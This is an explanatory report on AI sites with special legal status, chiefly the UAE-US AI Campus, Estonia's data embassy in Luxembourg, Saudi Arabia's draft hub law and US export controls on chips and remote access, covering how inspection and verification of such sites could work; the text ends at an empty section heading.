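# Protected AI sites: how compute and evaluation zones control what enters and leaves

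## What is a protected AI site, and do any exist?

The UAE-US AI Campus is a site of about 26 square kilometres near Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati company G42 and its mostly American partners plan to build up to five gigawatts of AI data centres. Only approved organisations that accept security rules, regular audits and oversight by both governments may receive advanced American chips there, according to the *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025).

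That makes the campus a protected AI site, meaning a place with a special legal status for training, running or testing AI and with rules on what may cross its boundary. "Protected AI site" is a convenient label rather than a legal term. Every large data centre has a fence, guards and badge readers, but a government has also given a protected site special status. That status usually brings privileges, such as a supply of chips, fast permits or immunity from search, usually in exchange for duties.

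Most of the campus does not exist yet, and its first 200 megawatts are 4 per cent of the planned five gigawatts. The American and Emirati presidents attended its launch in May 2025, according to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Within about a year the builder, Khazna Data Centers, had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and begun fitting them out, one of its executives says in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). At the end of October 2026 those buildings' 200 megawatts were still due "this year", and everything beyond the first one-gigawatt phase was still only planned, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

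### Inside an AI data centre

The computers in an AI data centre run on AI chips, such as Nvidia's well-known H100, which are built to do the huge amounts of arithmetic that AI models need. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training is the process that sets their values. The weights start out more or less random. The chips run a piece of text through the model, compare its guess at the next word with the actual next word, and adjust the weights slightly to make the correct word more likely. Thousands of chips repeat this over trillions of words and exchange results, so a large training run works best when the chips are close together. The computing used to train the most advanced models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

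Running a finished model takes the same kind of chip. The operator loads the weights, a user's question comes in over the network, and the answer goes back the same way. Distance adds delay, so it helps to run models near their users, whereas training can happen almost anywhere. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) gives this as one reason the two kinds of work may belong in different places. According to Ata's *UAE receives first batch of next-generation US AI chips*, the UAE's ambassador has argued that American technology in Abu Dhabi could eventually serve nearly half the world's population. Almost all of those people would have remote access, which is the use of a site's chips or models over a network.

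Data centres also host evaluation, the testing of a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Testers might ask the model to break into a mock company network and record how far it gets. They need the weights loaded and running, and need to know what else the model can reach from the machine it runs on.

### People, hardware and capabilities

People are the most familiar of the three things that cross the boundary of such a site. They include builders, technicians, guards, inspectors and visitors. Guards can check who these people are and what they carry, but not what they know.

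Hardware arrives by truck and leaves the same way for repair or scrap. In November 2025 the United States approved the sale of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and the Saudi company Humain, according to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. An H100 is small enough to smuggle, as Brookings notes, while the Cerebras WSE-3, a single chip about as wide as a dinner plate, is much harder to steal. Counting still reveals theft, because the number of chips in the racks should equal the number delivered minus the number sent out.

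Capabilities are whatever lets someone reproduce or use an AI system: the weights, the code, the training methods, and access to the running model. An inventory won't reveal their theft, because a copy can leave while the original stays. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. The copy can leave over the network or in a technician's pocket. Data leaving a site, whether by cable or on a storage device, is called egress. Training methods can also leave in an engineer's memory. An operator who controls people and hardware badly therefore has little hope of controlling capabilities. A remote user can also draw on a model's abilities for months without copying any weights.

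The timing of checks therefore matters more for capabilities than for chips. An inspector who finds chips missing can still search for them, and the exporter can withhold the next delivery. Once a file has left the site, nobody can recall it or confirm that every copy is gone, so controls on capabilities have to work before or as the file crosses the boundary.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board argues for monitoring computing hardware partly on the same grounds, that data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, while computing power is physical and governments can restrict it. Stolen weights are also useless without chips to run them. A criminal group might struggle to find the hardware, but a state with large data centres of its own would not, and Washington worries most about theft by such a state. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips, according to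 Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

### Security, verification and shelter

Officials who promise that a site will be "secure" can mean three quite different things.

One purpose of protection is to keep out thieves and saboteurs. Brookings says the likely culprits are foreign intelligence services, non-state groups and insiders, who might steal model weights, damage equipment, or gain covert access to watch or manipulate the AI systems. The operator is the defender here, and only the operator needs to know that the defences held.

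Verification differs from security against spies because the site's operator is the one under suspicion. A site could keep out every spy and still host a training run that a treaty forbids. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which the states in an agreement can assess each other's compliance. One party, the Prover, tries to show that it is following the rules, and the other, the Verifier, examines the evidence. The Prover's own cameras and logs are weak evidence if the Verifier thinks the Prover might have doctored them.

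Experts disagree about how far off this kind of proof is. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing if they adopted them today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that developers will be able to spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus among experts about what would work between states for one type of tool, checks built into computing hardware. Some estimated two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it impossible.

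Security and verification also conflict, because each inspector is another person with access to the site, and has more reason than most to examine it closely. The board warns that even basic facts, such as a site's location or computing capacity, can reveal strategically sensitive information.

The remaining purpose is to protect the site from seizure or attack, whether by the host government or by a hostile foreign state. Brookings points out that even a closely allied host may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. The host may also gain leverage because data centres are so expensive to move. A treaty or statute can restrict the host, but it does much less to stop a third country's drones. In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted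 in September, according to Reuters. Brookings concludes that no agreement with a host state can guarantee the physical safety of the computers. The United Nations had a similar experience in Bosnia in the 1990s, where declaring safe areas did not guarantee their protection.

Measures that serve one of these purposes can harm another. Big computing clusters are hard to hide, which helps verification but also makes them easier for an enemy to find. The National estimates that the campus's first gigawatt, at full load, would use almost three times as much electricity as all the data centres in the UAE do now. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces issued a video that named Stargate UAE, the first phase of the campus, as a potential target and included a map of its supposed location. Four unnamed sources have since told Reuters that the project will probably become a network of data centres across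 the country, and officials are considering underground halls and air defences. G42 says that work is progressing as planned. Dispersal would help protect the project against missiles but make it harder to guard and inspect, because every extra site has its own perimeter, gate and cables to the outside.

### Five kinds of site

The definition covers arrangements that have little in common except a boundary and government approval. Some are in use, and others are only proposals.

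| Kind of site | Who grants the status | What it protects | What the checks cover | Does it exist in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data embassy: computers in one country under another country's law | The host state, by agreement with the state that owns the data | The owner's data and servers, against the host's police and courts | Little that an outsider sees; the owner polices its own equipment and staff | Yes, for government records (Estonia keeps copies of state databases in Luxembourg); none known for training advanced AI |
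| Special compute zone: an area with faster permits and power for AI data centres | A national government | The building schedule | Planning and power; in some proposals, site security as well | In part: Britain has AI growth zones, while the bargain of speed for security duties is still mostly a proposal |
| Export-approved campus | The state that exports the chips, in agreement with the host | The exporter's technology, against diversion and unauthorised use | Chips, users, physical security and cybersecurity | Yes: Abu Dhabi has approval and its first chips, with the campus still under construction |
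| Evaluation site | A government, or a developer under a government's rules | The outside world, against the model under test; the model, against theft | Network connections, testers, test results | Testing is routine; no site is known to have a special legal status for it |
| Declared site under a treaty | The states that sign | Each signatory's confidence that the others obey the rules | Chips, and the computing done on them | No; proposals only |

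In this table, stronger legal protection does not mean more outside checks. The data embassy has the strongest legal protection of the five, but it works by keeping outsiders out, while a Verifier wants to be let in. Proposed treaty sites are meant to provide both protection and checks. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions neutral data centres that rival parties would build and guard together to run sensitive computations without exposing national secrets. One scheme that Harack and colleagues describe also needs a data centre that both sides have verified, along with special checking hardware in ordinary data centres. Nobody is known to have built such a site.

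No existing site is known to have legal protection, the power to enforce its rules, and checks on people, hardware and capabilities. The Abu Dhabi campus comes closest but falls short on each count. Its legal status rests on an export approval, which secures a supply of chips but does not exempt the campus from Emirati law or give Iran a reason to spare the buildings.

Checks seem to be running. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quotes a US State Department statement that describes G42's control system, the Regulated Technology Environment, as "already operational". The strongest public claim comes from the UAE Embassy, which says that American partners get continuous, verifiable visibility over the American chips. Both statements come from parties to the deal, and neither is evidence that anyone would notice a copied model. The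 promise of oversight by both governments is also less reassuring because the UAE's national security adviser controls G42, so the overseer and the operator are hard to tell apart on the Emirati side.

That leaves most of the enforcement to Washington. The US Commerce Department made its approvals conditional on security and reporting, and says it will monitor compliance continuously. Its most obvious sanction is to refuse the next shipment of chips. That is a serious threat while G42 still needs chips for nearly all of the planned five gigawatts, but it will weaken as more are installed. Refusing shipments also could not recover model weights that had already left the site.

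## What legal status can a state give an AI site?

The United States can set terms for the Abu Dhabi campus because American law controls who may buy the chips. A host state can give a site special status in other ways. It can limit the powers of its police and courts so that a foreign owner stays in charge inside the building, as Luxembourg has done for Estonia. It can also relax its planning rules so that companies can build faster. The choice affects anyone who later wants to enter the site and check what the computers are doing.

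### Estonia's server room in Luxembourg

Cyberattacks in 2007 showed Estonia how heavily its government depended on computers. In June 2017, Estonia signed an agreement to keep copies of state databases in Luxembourg, including the land, population and business registers, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026). The government could keep running from these copies if an attack destroyed the main servers at home. Euronews (2019) described this "data embassy" as just a room full of servers, and quoted Siim Sikkut, the Estonian government's chief information officer, as saying "it's our territory, our jurisdiction".

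Sikkut was exaggerating. The data centre is not an embassy in international law, according to the memorandum in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill that the government put before Luxembourg's parliament and that contains the agreement's text. The agreement falls under international and EU law, supplemented by Luxembourg law. Staff have no immunity, so the police could arrest a technician in the car park, but they could not enter the server room to do so.

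The protection covers the room, the machines and the data:

- Luxembourg may not search or requisition the premises, and creditors may not have them seized.
- No Luxembourg official may enter without approval from Estonia's representative. In a fire or other emergency that needs immediate action, Luxembourg may presume that approval.
- Luxembourg must guard the room against intrusion and damage as well as it guards its own facilities. The memorandum mentions NATO's standards for physical security.
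- Estonia's equipment is immune from legal process, and its data have the status of state archives, which nobody may search.
- Luxembourg may not censor or restrict communications with the room. Estonia may encrypt them, and the protection extends to storage devices.
- Estonia may not use the premises in a way that conflicts with the agreement's purpose or with international law.

Luxembourg has no right to check whether Estonia complies with that last clause. This hardly matters while the racks hold copies of a land register, which give Luxembourg little to fear, but it would matter a great deal if they held thousands of AI chips. The clause on communications would then be as much of a problem for Luxembourg as the one on entry, because Luxembourg could not stop a technician at the door and ask what was on the drive in her bag.

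Estonia or Luxembourg can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then return the data and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If it cannot tell who that is, it must protect the data as it would its own archives until a legal representative appears. This clause would be useful if a foreign power had occupied Estonia.

### Saudi Arabia's draft law

Saudi Arabia has proposed to offer many countries, as well as cloud companies, terms similar to those Luxembourg negotiated with one friendly government for a single room. The Saudi communications regulator opened a consultation on a draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025 and closed it a month later (CST, 2025). The draft is about whose law applies to computers, and it would create three classes of hub. Despite its title, it would not regulate AI, as the law firm CMS points out in *AI laws and regulation in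 Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

| Class of hub | Who would use it | Whose law would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government | That government's law alone |
| Extended | An operator, for itself or its users | The law of the guest country |
| Virtual | A service provider's customers | The law of the foreign state that the customer designates |

Bird & Bird's *KSA* (2025) sums up the principle as data following the law of its country of origin. In a virtual hub, one company could therefore host customers under different legal systems side by side. A Saudi promise not to interfere would not restrain the operator's home government. *Special Compute Zones*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), notes for example that the American CLOUD Act lets US authorities compel American companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

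The Saudi Council of Ministers could terminate any arrangement under the law, including an agreement with another state, to protect the kingdom's "safety, national security, and sovereignty", according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* (2025). After termination, the hub would keep its privileges for an agreed period or for up to 120 days, depending on its class.

The 120 days before a guest's privileges end might be enough to move a backup of government records. An AI company would also have time to save its model, since one terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection. Moving its chips would be harder because they need another building with a huge supply of power. CFG says one developer built the world's largest AI supercomputer in just four months, so a guest would have to match that speed to be running again when its privileges ended.

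Investors doubted the promise itself. In Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope*, Stephen Beard, who arranges property deals at Knight Frank in Dubai, called the draft "optically a fantastic move" but asked who decides the law in Saudi Arabia. The Saudi government can change a statute on its own, whereas Luxembourg needs Estonia's agreement to amend their treaty.

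Saudi Arabia does not seem to have adopted the law. CMS describes it as not enacted, and ComplexDiscovery still called it a draft in May 2026, a year after the consultation closed. Nvidia announced a deal to ship 18,000 of its advanced chips to Saudi Arabia in the week the consultation ended, according to Computer Weekly. The offer of legal protection may attract foreign customers, but the kingdom evidently did not need it to get hardware.

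Other Gulf states already have rules of this kind. A 2018 Bahraini law lets foreign states apply their own law to designated cloud systems in Bahrain, though the government approves each provider separately. The UAE has made data embassy agreements with France and Italy.

### Faster permits in return for security

A state that wants AI sites on its own soil and under its own law can offer companies faster construction instead of legal immunity. In *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes areas of the United States where companies could quickly build clusters of at least five gigawatts, each at least as large as the whole planned campus in Abu Dhabi. A cluster is a group of connected computers that can train a model together.

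Fist argues that American AI companies spend too little on security because they are racing one another. A company that spent enough to keep out China's best state-backed hackers would risk falling behind. The government could change this incentive by offering something every company wants and attaching security duties to it.

The companies want electricity. More than 70 per cent of the energy projects waiting to join the American grid withdraw because of the delay, Fist says, and a new transmission line takes ten years on average. Inside a zone, the government would shorten environmental reviews and lend money for new kinds of power plant. It would also use the Defense Production Act to make suppliers fill the zone's orders for gas turbines and transformers first.

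In return, companies would have to invest in defences against foreign intelligence services, with government help. Fist wants background checks for people who handle sensitive hardware or data, protected deliveries, screening of incoming devices, and official teams that try to break into the sites. These measures cover people and hardware well, but keeping the model itself inside would depend more on the secure networks and chips that he wants the government to help develop.

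Permits alone would give a government weak leverage, because it grants them once and the security has to last as long as the building. Loans give it leverage for longer, and Fist would attach security requirements to those too. But he does not explain what would happen to a company that finished its data centre and then let its security lapse.

Fist's full bargain remains a proposal, and the US government has so far moved faster on the permits than on the security. In January 2025, President Biden issued an order that offered federal land for AI data centres and set some security requirements, which Fist considered too weak. President Trump revoked it that July and signed another, which speeds up permits for large data centres and opens federal land to them. The Energy Department also chose four of its sites for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

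In Europe, CFG wants a single office to handle all the permits for a data centre within a legal deadline of 180 days. Projects that met clear environmental and technical standards would go ahead by default. CFG favours old coal plants as sites because they already have heavy grid connections and industrial zoning. It is worried about scale, citing figures from the research group Epoch AI that put about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in the EU and nearly 75 per cent in the United States.

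Security plays a smaller part in this plan. CFG would reserve only some zones for highly secured facilities, which would run systems for health, defence and elections. It suggests these facilities could also make the EU a trusted partner in international verification. The zones are a proposal from CFG, a think tank, which asked the European Commission to create them by Regulation, so that the rules would apply directly in every member state. CFG presented the zones as a way to deliver the Commission's planned Cloud and AI Development Act.

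A company in either kind of zone would remain under the host state's ordinary law, so the host's police and regulators could still get a warrant and go in. That would do little to reassure a rival state, which would have no right to join them. Fist suggests using legal protections for classified information to shield the projects from lawsuits, which would make the rival's position worse in one respect.

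### The American approval that disappeared

For a time, the United States had a special legal status for foreign data centres. In October 2024 the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), created the Data Center Validated End-User programme. American exporters normally needed a licence to send advanced chips to certain countries. Once BIS approved a data centre under the programme, suppliers could ship to it without applying for a licence each time, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* explains.

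An operator had to disclose a lot of information to qualify as a validated end user. The official rule, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Federal Register, 2024), sets out the conditions.

The applicant described the physical security at each location, such as round-the-clock monitoring, and explained which employees could enter the building or log in to its systems. BIS could then bar anyone who worked for a country or organisation of concern, including companies on its trade blacklist, the Entity List.

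The applicant also had to list its current and potential customers unless the law prevented it. After approval, the operator had to report twice a year on its stock of chips, its customers and what they used the computing power for. BIS could also cap how much computing power the operator sold to entities of concern. The operator could move chips within the country only to another of its approved sites.

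Applicants had to agree to on-site reviews by American officials, who would look for both diversion and misuse. Diversion means that chips go somewhere they shouldn't. Misuse is harder to see, because the wrong customer can use the chips over the network while every chip stays in its rack.

A company's national government had to approach the Commerce and State Departments and assure them that the technology would be used safely and securely. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy weighed those assurances along with the rest of the application. They could tailor the final conditions to each site, so the published rule is only a guide to the terms any one operator would have accepted.

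The Biden administration revised the programme in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Stricter baseline security duties were due to start on 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). By then the Trump administration had announced that it would not enforce the rule. The programme's guidelines remained in the regulations, and CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* still included them in August 2026.

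BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rescission ended the Validated End-User programme for data centres, as two law firms confirm in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It also removed the rule's export control on model weights.

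Under the replacement, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of chip performance in US export rules, and 12 million TPP is about 750 H100 chips. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting the work between buildings. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

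Exporters must find out how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre refuses to say, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about the forbidden use. This deals sensibly with operators who keep quiet, but it does less about operators who lie. The old programme addressed that problem, at least on paper, because operators agreed in advance to let American officials in. BIS can still require this access in an individual licence, and it has kept a form of prior approval for certain buyers in the Emirates.

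### Who can inspect an inviolable building?

Suppose Estonia rented a much bigger hall in a Gulf state on the same terms as its room in Luxembourg, and filled it with American AI chips under the old Validated End-User conditions. American officials could inspect the hall, because Estonia would have agreed to inspections to get the chips, but the host's own officials could not. The host government would have assured Washington that the chips were secure, but it would have no way to check.

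Inviolability therefore still allows inspections, but the guest can veto who inspects and when. A guest with something to hide could let the Americans inspect in March and refuse them in April.

The simplest remedy is for the guest to consent in advance. Under the Luxembourg agreement, Estonia approves entry case by case. A treaty for an AI site could approve in advance, say, four visits a year at two days' notice. The approval would also need to cover communications, so that inspectors could examine the network records and the drives leaving the building. Amrik Sangha, a consultant at the law firm Gateley, raised a related worry in Computer Weekly that, under the Saudi draft, private fibre-optic cables could carry foreign data "without monitoring".

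A guest that has given standing consent to inspections can still keep inspectors out, so the treaty would also have to penalize refusal. Ending the agreement is too slow if that takes 24 months. Instead, the guest's immunity could lapse after a refused visit, or the supplier could stop shipping chips until the inspectors got in, which would work only while the guest still wanted more.

A rule for emergencies could start from the Luxembourg agreement, which lets officials presume consent when there is a fire or similar danger. An AI system attacking outside computers from inside the hall might qualify, but a suspicion that the guest was training a forbidden model probably would not, because it involves no immediate danger to safety. The two governments could argue about borderline cases for months, because the agreement gives each of them two months just to name an arbitrator. A clause for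 AI sites would have to list the emergencies beforehand and limit what the host may do in each. Cutting the network connection, for instance, would stop an attack without showing the host any of the guest's data, but it would breach the Luxembourg agreement's ban on any restriction of communications.

The Saudi draft is a poor substitute for such a clause. Termination with up to 120 days' grace would come far too late to stop an attack, and the "sovereignty" ground is so broad that a guest could hardly predict when ministers would use it.

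Inspectors from a third country could deal with ordinary suspicion better than either government. The Luxembourg agreement already has a method for choosing neutral arbitrators. Each side names one, those two choose a chair who is a citizen of neither country, and the President of the International Court of Justice can fill any place left empty. The two governments could use the same method to appoint a standing panel of inspectors before any dispute began. The panel would answer only questions agreed beforehand, such as whether the hall contains more chips than the guest has declared. The host would get its answer without seeing the guest's data, and would have some basis for its assurances to the chip supplier.

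In May 2026 the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain published a framework for data embassies that contains some of these parts. ComplexDiscovery, in an account written with the help of AI, lists the framework's five headings as political commitment, legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and operating rules. The parties would log every request for access to data, including the host's, and an independent body such as a joint commission could review it. The framework also includes independent audits, exit plans, and AI safety evaluations that get stricter as the work gets more sensitive.

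It is non-binding guidance for negotiators, and it is also meant mainly to protect the guest from the host. The log would show when the host asked to see the guest's data, but not what the guest was running. Some of the recommended safeguards would make that harder to discover. One is confidential computing, in which the chips shield data even from the people who operate the machines. The safety evaluations come closer to inspection, though their value would depend on who carried them out and whether the host saw the results.

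Beard's question about who decides the law also applies to the framework. The Forum itself warns that these arrangements fail when a government's commitment ends with a change of leadership. An independent panel can report that a host has broken its promise but can't stop the host's police from entering the building.

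## How does the AI campus in Abu Dhabi control chips and users?

The controls on the Abu Dhabi campus grew out of a 2024 deal between Microsoft and G42. G42 used to work with the Chinese company Huawei, and American officials worried that Chinese companies might get restricted chips through the Gulf. Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, and G42 agreed to use American technology instead of Chinese, according to Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Around the same time, G42 promised US lawmakers that it would stop buying Chinese equipment and divest from Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*.

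The investment came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement that sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The embassy presents the agreement as the basis of the partnership between Microsoft and G42, developed in close consultation with both governments, so it may not be a treaty despite its name. That makes it hard to tell who would enforce it. Microsoft is well placed to notice a breach, but it also owns part of G42 and would lose money if the US government cut off the chips. The embassy lists the subjects the agreement covers but not its clauses, and it mentions no outside audit.

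Jonny Gannon, a former CIA officer, also helped Abu Dhabi meet Washington's security demands after investigating G42's links with China, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*.

### From the announcement to the first chips

In May 2025 the US and UAE governments announced the campus and a framework for cooperating on AI. G42 would build the campus's first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

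The chips took longer. BIS first let Microsoft, Oracle and other American companies use advanced chips in the Emirates. Smith said Microsoft had to meet "very strict conditions". G42 got its own approval for up to 35,000 chips in November 2025, after months of talks, partly about China. NDTV Profit reported that people familiar with the deal would not disclose what security conditions Washington had attached.

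On 9 May 2026 the UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed that the first batch of chips had arrived in the country, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). The chips had not necessarily reached the campus, where workers were still fitting out the first two buildings.

Al Otaiba expected the first 200 megawatts "very soon". They were almost finished in October 2026, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, but The National reported that month that it was unclear how far the first phase had progressed. The embassy's web page gives a figure of 500 megawatts for 2026, more than twice what the builder and Al Otaiba have promised. Whichever figure is right, the controls have so far applied to little at the campus itself, and officials may spread the rest of it across the country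 because of Iranian threats.

### The controls on the site

The broadest control is the Regulated Technology Environment, the security rules and audits that approved Emirati organisations must accept. Al Otaiba says that third parties will check compliance too. The US State Department has described the environment as G42's system, so G42 seems to have had a large part in designing the inspections it is subject to.

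Audits can work well on these terms. Banks write their own procedures and outside accountants test them, but readers of a bank's accounts know who the auditor was and what standard it applied. Al Otaiba's statement doesn't name an auditor or a standard, or explain what happens to a company that fails. Both governments can presumably see the results, but anyone else has to rely on what officials say, and those officials want the deal to succeed.

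The two governments also limit who may sell the computing power. They agreed to regulate access together and reserve it for American hyperscalers (large cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon) and other approved cloud providers, according to *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), a report by the Emirati state news agency WAM. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said American companies would operate the data centres and manage the cloud services.

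This control is practical because American cloud companies already screen customers and have a lot to lose by breaking American law. It also relies on those companies to screen individual users. A government can approve a dozen providers by name, but those providers could eventually have millions of customers, and the announcement doesn't specify how anyone would check that a provider was screening them properly.

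G42 is piloting a system called the Common Operating Picture to fill that gap. It is the basis for the UAE Embassy's claim that American partners can see how the chips are used. The system is supposed to track every workload and token (a short piece of text that a language model reads or writes) and verify that no forbidden person or company is using the machines.

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the system, saying it "could allow" American policymakers to see whether anyone was using G42's clusters improperly. He also called it voluntary, so G42 could switch it off without breaking any rule, unless one of the undisclosed licence conditions requires it. Helberg was talking about clusters that G42 owns and uses, so the system may not cover chips that belong to Microsoft, Oracle or the Emirati government.

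The embassy says that the tracking uses "advanced cryptography" but doesn't explain how. In a typical design, each machine would digitally sign its record of every job, so that any later change to the record would invalidate the signature. But a record that was false when it was signed would still have a valid signature. For example, if an approved customer secretly resold its computing time to a Chinese laboratory, the signed record might show only the approved customer.

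American officials could easily test the system by setting up a front company with hidden Chinese ownership, having it rent chips from G42, and seeing whether the system flagged it. The embassy does not mention this or any other test by outsiders.

G42 has also made promises to its customers that are hard to reconcile with the ones it made to Washington. In January 2026, it launched Greenshield, a service that offers client governments full legal authority and control over their data and systems wherever the computers are (G42, 2026). A foreign ministry that bought this service would probably not want American officials to watch its work. G42 could keep both sets of promises if the Common Operating Picture showed only who was using the chips and how much, but Washington would then have to trust someone else about what those customers were doing.

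### The rule of July 2026

In July 2026 BIS eased export licensing for G42. Exporters still need a licence to send advanced AI chips to the Emirates unless the final recipient and all the end users are on an approved list. The terms are in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration Regulations*, which took effect on 10 July.

| Recipient in the UAE | Terms for advanced AI chips |
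|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
| G42 and its cloud arm, Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies and government contractors | Licence needed unless BIS adds them to the list |

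The rule also moved the UAE into a group of close American partners that qualify for wider exemptions from export controls. BIS's reasons included the UAE's military and commercial ties with the United States and its help during the recent American operation against Iran. BIS said much less about data centres. The rule does not mention the Regulated Technology Environment or the Common Operating Picture, so the exemptions do not formally depend on either.

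The July rule is a big change from the Validated End-User programme, with its regular reports and on-site reviews. G42's November 2025 licence had security and reporting conditions, though only the parties to the deal could read them. Those conditions presumably still cover the chips G42 bought under that licence, but the July rule attaches no comparable published conditions to chips G42 buys without a licence.

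G42 and Core42 have the only approvals on the list with an expiry date. BIS said that if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to keep their status. Export-control specialists told EnterpriseAM, a business news service, that they had never seen such a clause and did not know how the companies could satisfy it. G42 might only have to register in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority stake to an American company. It could also put its most sensitive business under a separate American-controlled board. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake.

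The legal text is simpler than BIS's explanation of it. Under a note beneath the list, both approvals expire automatically on 6 April unless BIS announces otherwise. The note doesn't mention American companies, so even if G42 became an American company, the approvals would still expire unless BIS acted.

A place on the list does not override the rules about end use. For example, an exporter still needs a licence to supply a company headquartered in China, even if its servers are in Abu Dhabi. The law firm Covington says exporters also need one if the chips will train AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence on behalf of such a company. These rules depend on what the exporter knows or has reason to know, so Covington advises exporters to investigate before they ship.

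When BIS revised its rules in November 2026, it did not change the approved list. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) says that the UAE kept its favourable treatment, while Holland & Knight list a "new" licence requirement for the country. The accounts probably differ because of how the rules were drafted. The July rule relied on a worldwide licence requirement that BIS repealed in November, so BIS had to write a separate requirement for the UAE to keep the same arrangement. Companies outside the list still need licences, but BIS now reviews their applications with a presumption of approval.

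The November limit on remote access for Chinese companies applies to companies on the list. The threshold is about 750 H100 chips, which is well under 2 per cent of the computing power of G42's 35,000 GB300 chips, because a GB300 is much faster than an H100.

### One server's journey

Suppose G42 orders a server full of Nvidia chips in January 2027, while its exemption is still in force.

1. The exporter looks up G42 on the approved list and finds that it needs no licence. It must still ask how the data centre screens its customers and who owns them. It also has to warn G42 that a later change of use could require permission, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. BIS makes no decision about this particular shipment.
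2. The server lands in the Emirates, a busy transit hub with a history of smuggling through Dubai. BIS has an export control officer in the country who works with the local authorities against illegal trade. The July rule sets no number of servers for the officer to inspect.
3. G42 installs the server. The security rules of the Regulated Technology Environment should apply from here, including the audits. The building need not be on the campus, because BIS approved G42 as a company. The list has a column for addresses, but BIS left it empty.
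4. A cloud provider starts to sell time on the server. The two governments are supposed to have approved the provider, and the provider is supposed to check its customers.
5. A customer logs in from another country. If the server belongs to G42, the Common Operating Picture should record the job and show American partners who is using the chips.
6. A year later, a Chinese-owned company rents a large part of the data centre. The owner or operator must get permission from BIS if the total goes over the limit, even though the chips have not moved. BIS would learn of the change only if the operator reported it or someone else noticed.
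7. G42 replaces the server with a newer model. It can pass the old one to another approved recipient in the Emirates, including the armed forces, without a licence. A transfer to anyone else in the country would need one.

Most of these steps depend on someone with a commercial interest in the sale. The exporter wants to sell the server, the provider wants to rent it out, and G42 wants to satisfy both. American officials could intervene at several points, but the July rule does not require any of them to see the server.

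The transfer to the armed forces is perhaps the strangest step. Helberg described the Common Operating Picture as a check on G42's clusters, but an army has good reasons not to let foreigners monitor its computers. A server could therefore move from the most closely monitored owner on the list to one of the least monitored without breaking the licensing rules. The end-use rules would still apply, but somebody would have to know about the forbidden use.

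### How much leverage does Washington have?

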